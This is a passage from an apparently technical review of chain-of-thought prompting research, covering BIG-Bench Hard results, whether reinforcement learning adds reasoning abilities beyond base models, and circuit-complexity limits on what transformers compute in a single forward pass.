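Suzgun and colleagues' division into algorithmic and language tasks is a less reliable guide to which tasks benefit from written steps. Closing nested brackets is algorithmic, but in the same run steps lowered the score from 32.0% to 21.2%. Word sorting is also algorithmic and gained almost nothing, perhaps because the model reads tokens rather than individual letters. One misplaced word also makes the whole list wrong. Hyperbaton is a language task, yet steps raised its score from 66.0% to 94.8%. English adjectives follow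 a fairly fixed order (opinion, size, age, shape, color and so on), so a model can label each adjective and check the sequence. Writing out steps seems to help when a question breaks down into small steps that the model can do correctly, whatever its subject.

### Newer models

The same tasks still gain the most from step-by-step prompting. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open-weight models from 2024 on 23 of the 27 BBH files, without exemplars. One prompt told the model to reason step by step, and the other told it to give just the answer.

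| Task | LLaMA 3.1 8B, answer at once | LLaMA 3.1 8B, steps | Qwen 2.5 7B, answer at once | Qwen 2.5 7B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (three) | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| Web of lies | 51 | 92 | 58 | 95 |
| Temporal sequences | 78 | 89 | 73 | 79 |
| Causal judgement | 53 | 59 | 56 | 55 |
| Ruin names | 71 | 62 | 54 | 51 |
| Movie recommendation | 63 | 53 | 66 | 60 |

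When they had to answer at once, both models were still at or near chance on multistep arithmetic, shuffled objects and web of lies. When they wrote out steps, they did about as well as the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM or better, apart from a shortfall of a few points on web of lies, with less than a sixtieth as many parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model in 2022 did not benefit from writing out steps on any of the three tasks. Training probably explains the difference. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now include a great deal of step-by-step reasoning in post-training.

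The length of the written steps does not explain the gains. Qwen averaged 381 tokens per movie question and lost 6 points, but it averaged 260 per arithmetic question and gained 87. Longer chains can also create more chances for error. LLaMA's chains on shuffled objects grew from 136 tokens with three objects to 307 with seven, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 45%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested one size from each model family, so their results show how writing out steps affects a particular model, but not how the effect changes with size. Codex made large gains on BBH when it wrote out steps, but the Codex averages that later papers reprint have the same limitation. Fu and colleagues list only one Codex model, and OpenAI did not disclose its size.

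*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models of different sizes in eight series, each from one developer. On BBH, larger models gained more from writing out steps in six of the eight series when the baseline prompt just asked for the final answer. They gained more in all eight when the researchers forced a direct answer for the baseline by writing its opening for the model and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens.

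The two baselines differ because many newer models write out some working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. On BBH, 32% of responses to such prompts ran past 16 tokens, and 44% of a sample of these long responses contained a reasoning step. This baseline already includes part of the benefit of CoT prompting, so the measured gain is too small. The 2022 answer-only prompts probably led to less written-out working, because their exemplars showed bare answers. When Ariel and colleagues added five such exemplars to GSM8K prompts, the share of long responses fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

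On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, larger models gained more from writing out steps than smaller ones did in only four of the eight series with forced answers. This may be because smaller models now also gain a lot from steps in mathematics, so size matters less.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the more difficult successor to BBH, finds that similar tasks benefit. It compares o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to write long chains of steps, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The reasoning model had its largest advantages in counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, and made limited progress on softer skills. The two models differ in more than the steps they write, so this is weaker evidence than changing the prompt for a single model. The paper also compares larger and smaller models. Gains from size were smallest on humor, common sense and causal reasoning,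 and largest on tasks that chain many inferences or apply an algorithm. The one clear exception was sarcasm, which larger models were much better at recognizing.

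## The view that the models already had the ability

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that answer-only tests substantially underestimate what language models can do. On this view, PaLM already had the ability to solve the web of lies task when it was scoring 50%, and the written steps only revealed it. The case for this view is that the researchers left the weights unchanged and supplied only three worked examples, far too few for ordinary training. The same three examples took the largest PaLM to about 100% but left the smallest near chance, so the larger model must already have had something the smallest lacked.

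Gwern (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, had put the general point to users of GPT-3 two years earlier: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at something, Gwern could usually find another prompt or other settings that worked, and concluded that "the failure was mine". One prompt that works shows that the model can do the task, but one that fails leaves countless others untried. (A single right answer proves little on a yes-or-no task, so a prompt "works" only if it lifts scores clearly above chance.)

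However, unchanged weights do not show that the model already had the ability, because a prompt can supply a new method without changing the weights. A stronger test is whether a prompt that contains no method can bring out the ability.

### One sentence in place of the examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, whatever the task, and the model wrote out its reasoning. Then they gave the model the question and that reasoning again with a second cue, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that a program could grade. The comparison prompt also had no examples but asked for the answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT.

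| Task | Answer at once | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Date understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (three) | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Coin flip | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The shuffled objects row is the most informative because it covers a BBH task with a flat answer-only curve. The model scored at chance when it answered immediately, and the added sentence contains no information about swaps, so any method for following them must have come from training. The coin flip row exaggerates the gain. The task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people each flip it or leave it, and a score of 12.8% on a yes-or-no question suggests that the model gave unusable answers. With a different answer cue, it scored 53.8% without the added sentence and 87.8% with it.

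Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. That model was not instruction-tuned, so the effect does not depend on instruction tuning. Solved examples without steps helped much less than the sentence did. With eight of them, text-davinci-002 reached only 15.6%.

Eight worked examples still did best, taking text-davinci-002 to 48.7% and PaLM to 56.9%. Compared with a baseline of no examples and no steps, the general sentence produced about 80% of the gain that the worked examples did for text-davinci-002 and about 70% for PaLM. So most of the gain from CoT prompting on grade-school mathematics did not depend on showing the model a method.

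### Changing the decoding and leaving the prompt alone

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed even the instruction to reason, "Let's think step by step." They gave the model just the question and changed only how a program picked tokens from its predictions. Greedy decoding, the usual method in such tests, takes the most probable token every time. Wang and Zhou instead started an answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily.

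Some of the ten answers contained reasoning. For example, PaLM 2 Large, from the family that succeeded PaLM, was asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Its greedy answer was "odd", which is wrong. The fourth most probable first token led to "1964, an even year".

To choose among the ten without knowing the right answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred each token of its final answer to the runner-up:

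Δ = average over answer tokens of [P(most probable token) − P(second most probable token)]

The greedy answer about Cage had a Δ of 0.117, while the answer "1964, an even year" had a Δ of 0.949. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the answer with the highest Δ contained written reasoning.

Picking answers this way raised PaLM 2 Large from 57% to 95% on the birth-year questions and from 34.8% to 63.2% on GSM8K, where the instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 67.8%. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6% on GSM8K, because most samples began with a direct answer. On the birth-year questions, greedy scores stayed flat across the sizes of PaLM 2, while the new method came close to perfect at the larger sizes, even though the prompt contained no worked steps.

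The same method did much less for the BBH tasks. On web of lies, it raised the score from 76% to 87% with three statements, but only from 53.6% to 57.6% with the five used in BBH. Object counting rose from 36.0% to 39.2%. The model often produced a correct chain when a solution took one or two steps, but it struggled with three or more. On web of lies, it wrote out steps but lost track of who was telling the truth, and it did arithmetic from left to right, ignoring the order of operations.

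Wang and Zhou concluded that the worked examples for BBH do more "teaching" than prompts for ordinary mathematics problems. This poses a problem for the view that the models already had the ability, because web of lies is its main example. On that task, three worked examples took PaLM to about 100%, while a search through ten answers generated without worked examples left PaLM 2 below 60%. The comparison is loose because the models are different.

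### A little more training on the same text

U-PaLM, the further-trained PaLM described in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, seems to support the view in another way. Google's researchers trained PaLM on 1.3 billion more tokens from the same mix of text it had already seen, using about 0.16% extra compute. Its score on navigate, measured with five answer-only exemplars, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. If PaLM had lacked the knowledge that navigate requires, so little training on familiar text should not have supplied it.

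But the researchers changed more than the amount of training. For half of the additional training, U-PaLM had to fill in missing passages instead of continuing a text. They also let each token of the input draw on later tokens, whereas PaLM's could draw only on earlier ones, and they think this explains the gain on navigate. Even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on that task. PaLM may therefore have lacked a suitable way of processing the question. The result supports the claim that a flat curve doesn't always call for a larger model more strongly than it supports the claim that PaLM itself could already do the task.

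### Reinforcement learning and the base model

The same debate now extends to reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The disagreement is over whether RL gives the model new abilities or makes it more likely to produce solutions that the base model (the model before RL) could already produce occasionally.

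Researchers usually approach this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and the harder one never. The average scores are:

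| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL looks like a huge improvement on an ordinary test with one attempt, but the base model scores much higher when both models get 100 attempts. This is because RL made one solution reliable and stopped the model from finding the other.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems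 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

To check whether the base model had reached correct answers by luck, the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, five of six did. The researchers concluded that the abilities of current RL models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

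*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (autumn 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps of RL beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

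Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, about 4% of the time, the researchers used the RL model's token. The base model wrote everything else. This mixture solved 18.4% of problems per attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model. The base model alone solved 13.2% when it was made to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word.

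So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed the RL model's choices at a few points. Copying a simple habit of the RL model was not enough. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", another word the RL model used often, accuracy fell to 4.5%. At 256 attempts, the base and RL models were nearly level at 61.6% and 61.4%, while the mixture reached 67.5%.

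### Replies to the pass@k argument

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They used another language model to judge every solution and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the RL model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts by this measure, although the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k. RL made little difference on MATH-500, an easier set, because the base model soon found correctly reasoned solutions, and it brought no improvement on Minerva.

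Luck is a serious problem at these values of *k*. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked only a handful of problems by hand, while Wen and colleagues checked all of them using a judge that makes mistakes. Luck matters less in programming, since guessing almost never produces code that passes every test. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up there too, but Wen and colleagues cite another team's RL model that kept its lead.

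Other researchers accept that ordinary RL adds little at high *k* and ask why. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace it to the way a common training method, GRPO, scores a group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and its weight in training is

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

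If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training favors whatever is in the right answers. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero), so the model learns nothing from problems it can't yet solve.

To address this, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RL. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models' average, whereas plain RL left it 0.5 points below. Since the new methods came from a teacher, this fits Yue and colleagues' result on distillation. It also shows that a model may need only a few examples to learn to solve a problem it failed 256 times.

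RL may do more for models that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model a search tool and 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 and the RL model 81. The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the RL model gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, RL would have done at least this well about one time in nine.

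A more basic disagreement is about whether RL can teach models to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models trained on chains of small algebra problems, in which each part needs the result of the one before. If earlier training included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it included none, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports something similar in mathematics: after RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends that developers train on combined tasks, which also improves the single skills.

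Models do go further after some practice at combining skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% on three-part problems after RL without combined problems, and 69.4% after RL that included two-part problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models handled more numbers than they had trained on and found solutions with unfamiliar structures.

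The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a current, conditional consensus that RL sharpens what the base model already gets right and may add new behavior near the limit of its ability. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but nearly all of the evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it can't show what much longer RL does to the largest models.

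### What "already had" can mean

Much of the dispute about BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) comes from treating three abilities as one: knowing each step of a task, working through the steps in writing, and giving the answer immediately, without writing out the steps.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that large models could already do the individual steps. The largest Flan-PaLM answered all 250 web of lies questions correctly when it wrote out its steps. A model that judged each of the five statements correctly 95% of the time would get all five right on only 77% of questions, so the individual judgments must have been almost perfect. The exemplars could not have supplied those judgments, because the questions were new. This evidence does not extend to the 8-billion-parameter model, which stayed at chance with the same prompt.

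Whether the models could already chain the steps depends on how much help is allowed. On birth years and grade-school mathematics, large models often did it with a general sentence or no prompting. With the general sentence, text-davinci-002 closed about a third of the gap between chance and a perfect score on three shuffled objects. On the full version of web of lies, PaLM 2 barely beat guessing when it wrote chains unprompted. The algebra experiments in *Select and Improve* show that a model can succeed at each step separately and still be unable to link them. For the harder BBH tasks, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that large models could carry out the procedure after seeing three examples of it.

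None of this evidence suggests that the models of 2022 could reliably answer without writing out their reasoning first. When they had to answer directly, even the largest Flan-PaLM did little or no better than guessing on web of lies and three shuffled objects. Kojima's and Wang and Zhou's methods both worked by getting the model to write before answering, and U-PaLM's gain on navigate required further training. The answer-only tests were about right on how well the models could answer directly, though they missed how much written reasoning would help. Direct answers may have been limited because a single pass allows only a certain number of dependent steps.

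## The view that a single pass could not do the task

A model that has to answer immediately does all its computation in the few forward passes that produce the answer, often just one. If one pass doesn't provide enough computation for the task, written steps add computation that the network otherwise lacks, rather than only bringing out an existing ability.

Within a single pass, each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a calculation can have at most as many dependent stages as the network has layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compare the network to a circuit that gets wider as the input grows but never deeper. Writing out a reply removes this limit, because each token becomes input to the next pass and goes through all the layers again. One pass through the 96 layers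 of the largest GPT-3 allows 96 dependent stages, while a reply of 100 tokens allows up to 9,600.

Researchers have begun to measure this limit in real models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the longest computation possible without readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) reports that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

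### Three classes of circuits

Researchers prove results about such limits by comparing networks with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Each input length *n* has its own circuit, and a complexity class limits how size and depth may grow with *n*. In all three classes below, size may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

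| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed | NOT, plus AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Is any input a 1? |
| TC⁰ | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Proportional to log *n* | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs | What is the value of a nested Boolean formula? |

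Majority gates let a circuit count, which AC⁰ circuits can't do over long inputs. AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute parity. Circuits in NC¹ have logarithmic depth, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of stages.

TC⁰ contains everything in AC⁰, and NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved it, so the theorems below assume it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that no one has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. NC¹-complete problems are the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that a TC⁰ solution to one of them would give TC⁰ solutions to every problem in NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, a network confined to TC⁰ can't solve any NC¹-complete problem for inputs of every length.

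### What written steps add, in theory

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied these classes to the transformer, the type of network behind all the models discussed here. They assumed a fixed number of layers and limited precision (the number of bits the network uses for each number). If the precision stays constant as the input grows, a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with log *n*, the limit is TC⁰ (their proof covers numbers with a fixed decimal point).

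Precision matters because attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens, takes weighted averages over the whole input. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that averaging *n* numbers at logarithmic precision requires gates that can count. Real models have a fixed number of bits, which can be restrictive. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2, a Meta model, accepts 4,096 tokens but uses a 16-bit format with no number between 256 and 258.

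A transformer can compute more if it writes intermediate steps. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, if the vectors that represent its tokens grow with log *n*. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate. The position encoding, which marks a token's place in the sequence, also specifies the next gate and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the rest of the layer applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result.

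Their smallest example computes "*x*₂ and not *x*₁". With *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the first written token is NOT 0 = 1, and the second is 1 AND 1 = 1. A deeper circuit needs more tokens but no more layers, because each written result becomes input to the network's first layer. This only works if the tokens contain the results, which fits the finding that writing rows of dots instead does not help.

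A very short chain adds no power of this kind. If the model writes *T* binary tokens, there are 2ᵀ possible chains, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. When *T* is log₂ *n*, there are only *n* chains to check, so the limit remains AC⁰ or TC⁰. When *T* equals *n*, this method would need an exponentially large circuit. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with a simplified form of attention and logarithmic precision solve exactly the polynomial-time problems if their chains can be polynomially long.

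These theorems are about which weights could exist. Li and colleagues build the circuit into the network by hand and allow a different network for each input length, so their construction doesn't show that training on text would produce anything similar.

The researchers therefore also trained small transformers from scratch to compose permutations (reorderings) of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. In another version, they used the intermediate results as training targets but did not feed them back to the network as input. Those networks did worse than the ones that wrote steps, particularly when they had few layers, so the benefit of steps did not come only from the extra information in training.

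### One question worked both ways

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) reprints a BBH question with five objects. Alice starts with a pink ball, Bob with a white one, Claire with a red one, Dave with a purple one and Eve with a yellow one. Alice swaps with Dave, then Claire with Eve, Alice with Bob, Dave with Claire, and finally Alice with Claire. The task is to say which ball Alice has at the end.

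Five letters can describe any arrangement of the balls. They show whose original ball Alice, Bob, Claire, Dave and Eve hold, in that order. The starting arrangement is ABCDE, and the first swap changes it to DBCAE. Each swap is a permutation, and composing all five swaps gives the answer.

A network that answers in a single pass can't write down the arrangement after each swap, but it can combine neighboring swaps in parallel, because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same.

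| Round | Combined permutations |
|---|---|
| Start | DBCAE, ABEDC, BACDE, ABDCE, CBADE |
| 1 | DBEAC (swaps 1–2), BADCE (swaps 3–4), CBADE (swap 5) |
| 2 | BDAEC (swaps 1–4), CBADE (swap 5) |
| 3 | ADBEC (all five swaps) |

In round 2, for example, BADCE means that Alice and Bob trade what they hold, and so do Claire and Dave. Applying this to DBEAC gives BDAEC. The final result starts with A, so Alice has her pink ball back.

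Each round roughly halves the number of permutations, so *n* swaps take about log₂ *n* rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can work this way if they have

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. The result covers all regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, and these include the five-object problem. Doubling the number of swaps requires only four more layers.

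The written method is simpler. The BBH exemplars, which *Meta-Reasoning* (2023) reprints for three objects, list who holds what after every swap. For this question, the same method gives:

| After | Alice | Bob | Claire | Dave | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pink | white | red | purple | yellow |
| Swap 1 | purple | white | red | pink | yellow |
| Swap 2 | purple | white | yellow | pink | red |
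| Swap 3 | white | purple | yellow | pink | red |
| Swap 4 | white | purple | pink | yellow | red |
| Swap 5 | pink | purple | white | yellow | red |

To write each row, the model needs only the row above and one swap. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are then enough, in theory, for any number of swaps.

### Which BBH tasks the theory covers

The theory fits the larger shuffling tasks best. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use almost the same problem, swaps among five balls, as their main example of an NC¹-complete task. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), permutation tracking becomes NC¹-complete at five objects, so the seven-object version is at least as hard.

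With three objects, the problem is in TC⁰. If the three people sit in a circle, every arrangement of the balls is either a rotation of the original or a mirror image of a rotation. Each swap changes the arrangement from one kind to the other and adds a rotation, whose direction depends on how many swaps have already happened. A circuit can therefore find the final arrangement by counting. Permutations of five objects do not break down into counting problems in this way.

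Web of lies is also in TC⁰. Each accusation of lying reverses the answer and each endorsement leaves it unchanged, so the task is essentially parity, which means determining whether a count is odd or even. In the earlier example with Fay, Jerry and Vina, only Vina accuses anyone, so the number of accusations is odd and Vina lies. If the first person is a liar, that counts as one more reversal. Navigate mostly involves adding up moves in each direction, and TC⁰ circuits can add long lists of numbers.

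The table compares this with the answer-only scores of the largest Flan-PaLM.

| Task | Class of the general problem | Chance (%) | Answer-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects (three) | TC⁰ | 33 | 32.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (five) | NC¹-complete | 20 | 25.2 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (seven) | At least as hard as five | 14 | 23.6 |
| Web of lies | TC⁰ | 50 | 59.6 |
| Navigate | TC⁰ | 50 | 67.2 |

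If the TC⁰ limit had caused the flat curves, the model should have beaten chance by the most with three objects. But it was at chance with three and about 10 points above chance with seven. Boolean formula evaluation doesn't fit this explanation either. The general problem is NC¹-complete, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), but BBH's Boolean expressions task was not among those that Wei, Tay and colleagues listed as flat.

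The stricter AC⁰ limit does not clearly explain web of lies. It rules out parity at constant precision only for sufficiently long inputs, and the BBH questions have five statements. Small transformers can learn parity without written steps. Four-layer networks trained by He and colleagues solved it in 15 of 18 runs. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough, which they see as consistent with their theorem because their sequences were short and 16-bit numbers were precise enough for the counting involved.

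### Short questions and what training finds

The main objection to the single-pass view is that the theorems concern inputs that keep growing, whereas BBH questions are short. The five-object question, for example, has five swaps. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers are enough for sequences of about 60 steps (their introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding), and the 96 layers of the largest GPT-3 would be enough for about four million.

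Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved another theorem in 2024 that needs no unproven assumption about circuits, but it applies only to extremely long prompts. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the theorem takes effect only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

Experiments with small networks also show that a few layers can be enough. He and colleagues trained transformers to compose even permutations of five objects without written steps, with the correct running result as the training target at every position. Two-layer networks could track about 8 permutations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. In similar experiments, Merrill and Sabharwal found that the number of layers needed grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, as their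 theory predicts. By their fitted curve, 24 layers handle about 300 permutations. So a two-layer network that does nothing else can track more permutations than a five-object BBH question has swaps.

He and colleagues extended the theory from worst cases to average accuracy, which is what benchmarks measure. They proved, under a hardness assumption, that as random sequences of even permutations get longer, the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach approaches that of guessing, 1 in 60. Their small networks scored 100% with written steps at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced those steps with text that held no results, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Problems of this kind require written steps beyond some length, but BBH questions are far shorter than that.

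Training also may not find every solution that a network can express. He and colleagues tested another set of 60 operations that a TC⁰ circuit can combine. On sequences of 128, networks trained without written steps got only 25% right, the score they would get by working out the part that needs only counting and guessing the rest. Merrill and colleagues had already found that transformers needed more and more layers for longer sequences of the same operations. They couldn't tell whether transformers are unable to represent the shallow solution or training fails to find it.

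A further experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in training. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only some of the running results. Only networks that wrote every result succeeded, and even those that wrote every second result stayed at chance. Circuit theory does not explain this, because a chain half as long still grows with the input, and networks of the same depth could track about 30 permutations without writing anything.

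Large language models can fail at far shorter lengths. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a puzzle about an object that can face 60 ways. The prompt listed a series of rotations and a table of what each one does. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even with four rotations. They did equally badly when the rotations added up like minutes on a clock, which a shallow circuit can handle. Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight when it wrote out steps. A shortage of layers can't explain a failure to add four numbers, so the models must have lacked a learned way to read the table and combine its entries in one pass.

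The same distinction applies to the BBH results. Some network of PaLM's depth could almost certainly answer the shuffling and web of lies questions in one pass. It fits the evidence much better to say that training on ordinary text had taught PaLM to carry out each step but had not taught it a one-pass method for these tasks. U-PaLM's gain on navigate supports this, because it required neither written steps nor more layers.

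### Accuracy as the number of steps grows

Kurtulush's August 2026 study tested whether the number of dependent steps matters on ordinary benchmarks. It ran three instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks: 800 questions each from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and 164 programming problems from HumanEval. When answering directly, the models could write up to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. With CoT prompting, they could write up to 2,048. Each cell gives the direct score followed by the CoT score, in percent.

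| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The pattern across benchmarks matches what Sprague and colleagues had found. More informative is the comparison within each mathematics benchmark, which Kurtulush made by sorting the problems by estimated number of steps. For GSM8K, the estimate was the number of calculator operations in the solution, and for MATH it was based on the number of equations. These are the scores of the largest model:

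| Estimated steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, CoT | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, CoT | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

CoT scores dropped by only about 5 points on the longer problems, though the longest GSM8K group has just 14 problems. If the longer problems were harder in every way, CoT scores should have fallen steeply too. Memorized answers don't explain the gap between the prompts either. CoT prompting still added 60 to 65 points on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems.

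The results do not show that the number of layers set the limit. The largest model has 64 layers, yet its accuracy on GSM8K when answering directly fell sharply between three-step and four-step problems. Llama, with 32 layers, answered directly less accurately than the smaller Qwen model with 28. Kurtulush also acknowledges that the CoT prompt gave the models both more computation and a place to store intermediate results, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

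Before the full experiment, Kurtulush predicted that written steps would hurt performance on MMLU, where most questions seemed to need little sequential work, but they did not. An earlier draft had reported large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge because of a scoring error. The scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D in a reply as the answer, so it recorded "A" for many replies that discussed option A first.

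The only clear loss in the corrected results is on HumanEval, where asking the smallest model to reason first lowered its score by 28.7 points. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. This comparison is less clean than the others because a direct answer could contain 256 tokens of code, enough to work through a problem in the code itself. Oddly, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen also beat the 32-billion one at writing code directly, by 74.4% to 62.2%. Some of that difference may come from formatting, since an earlier version gave the larger model 15.9% because leftover formatting markers made correct programs crash.

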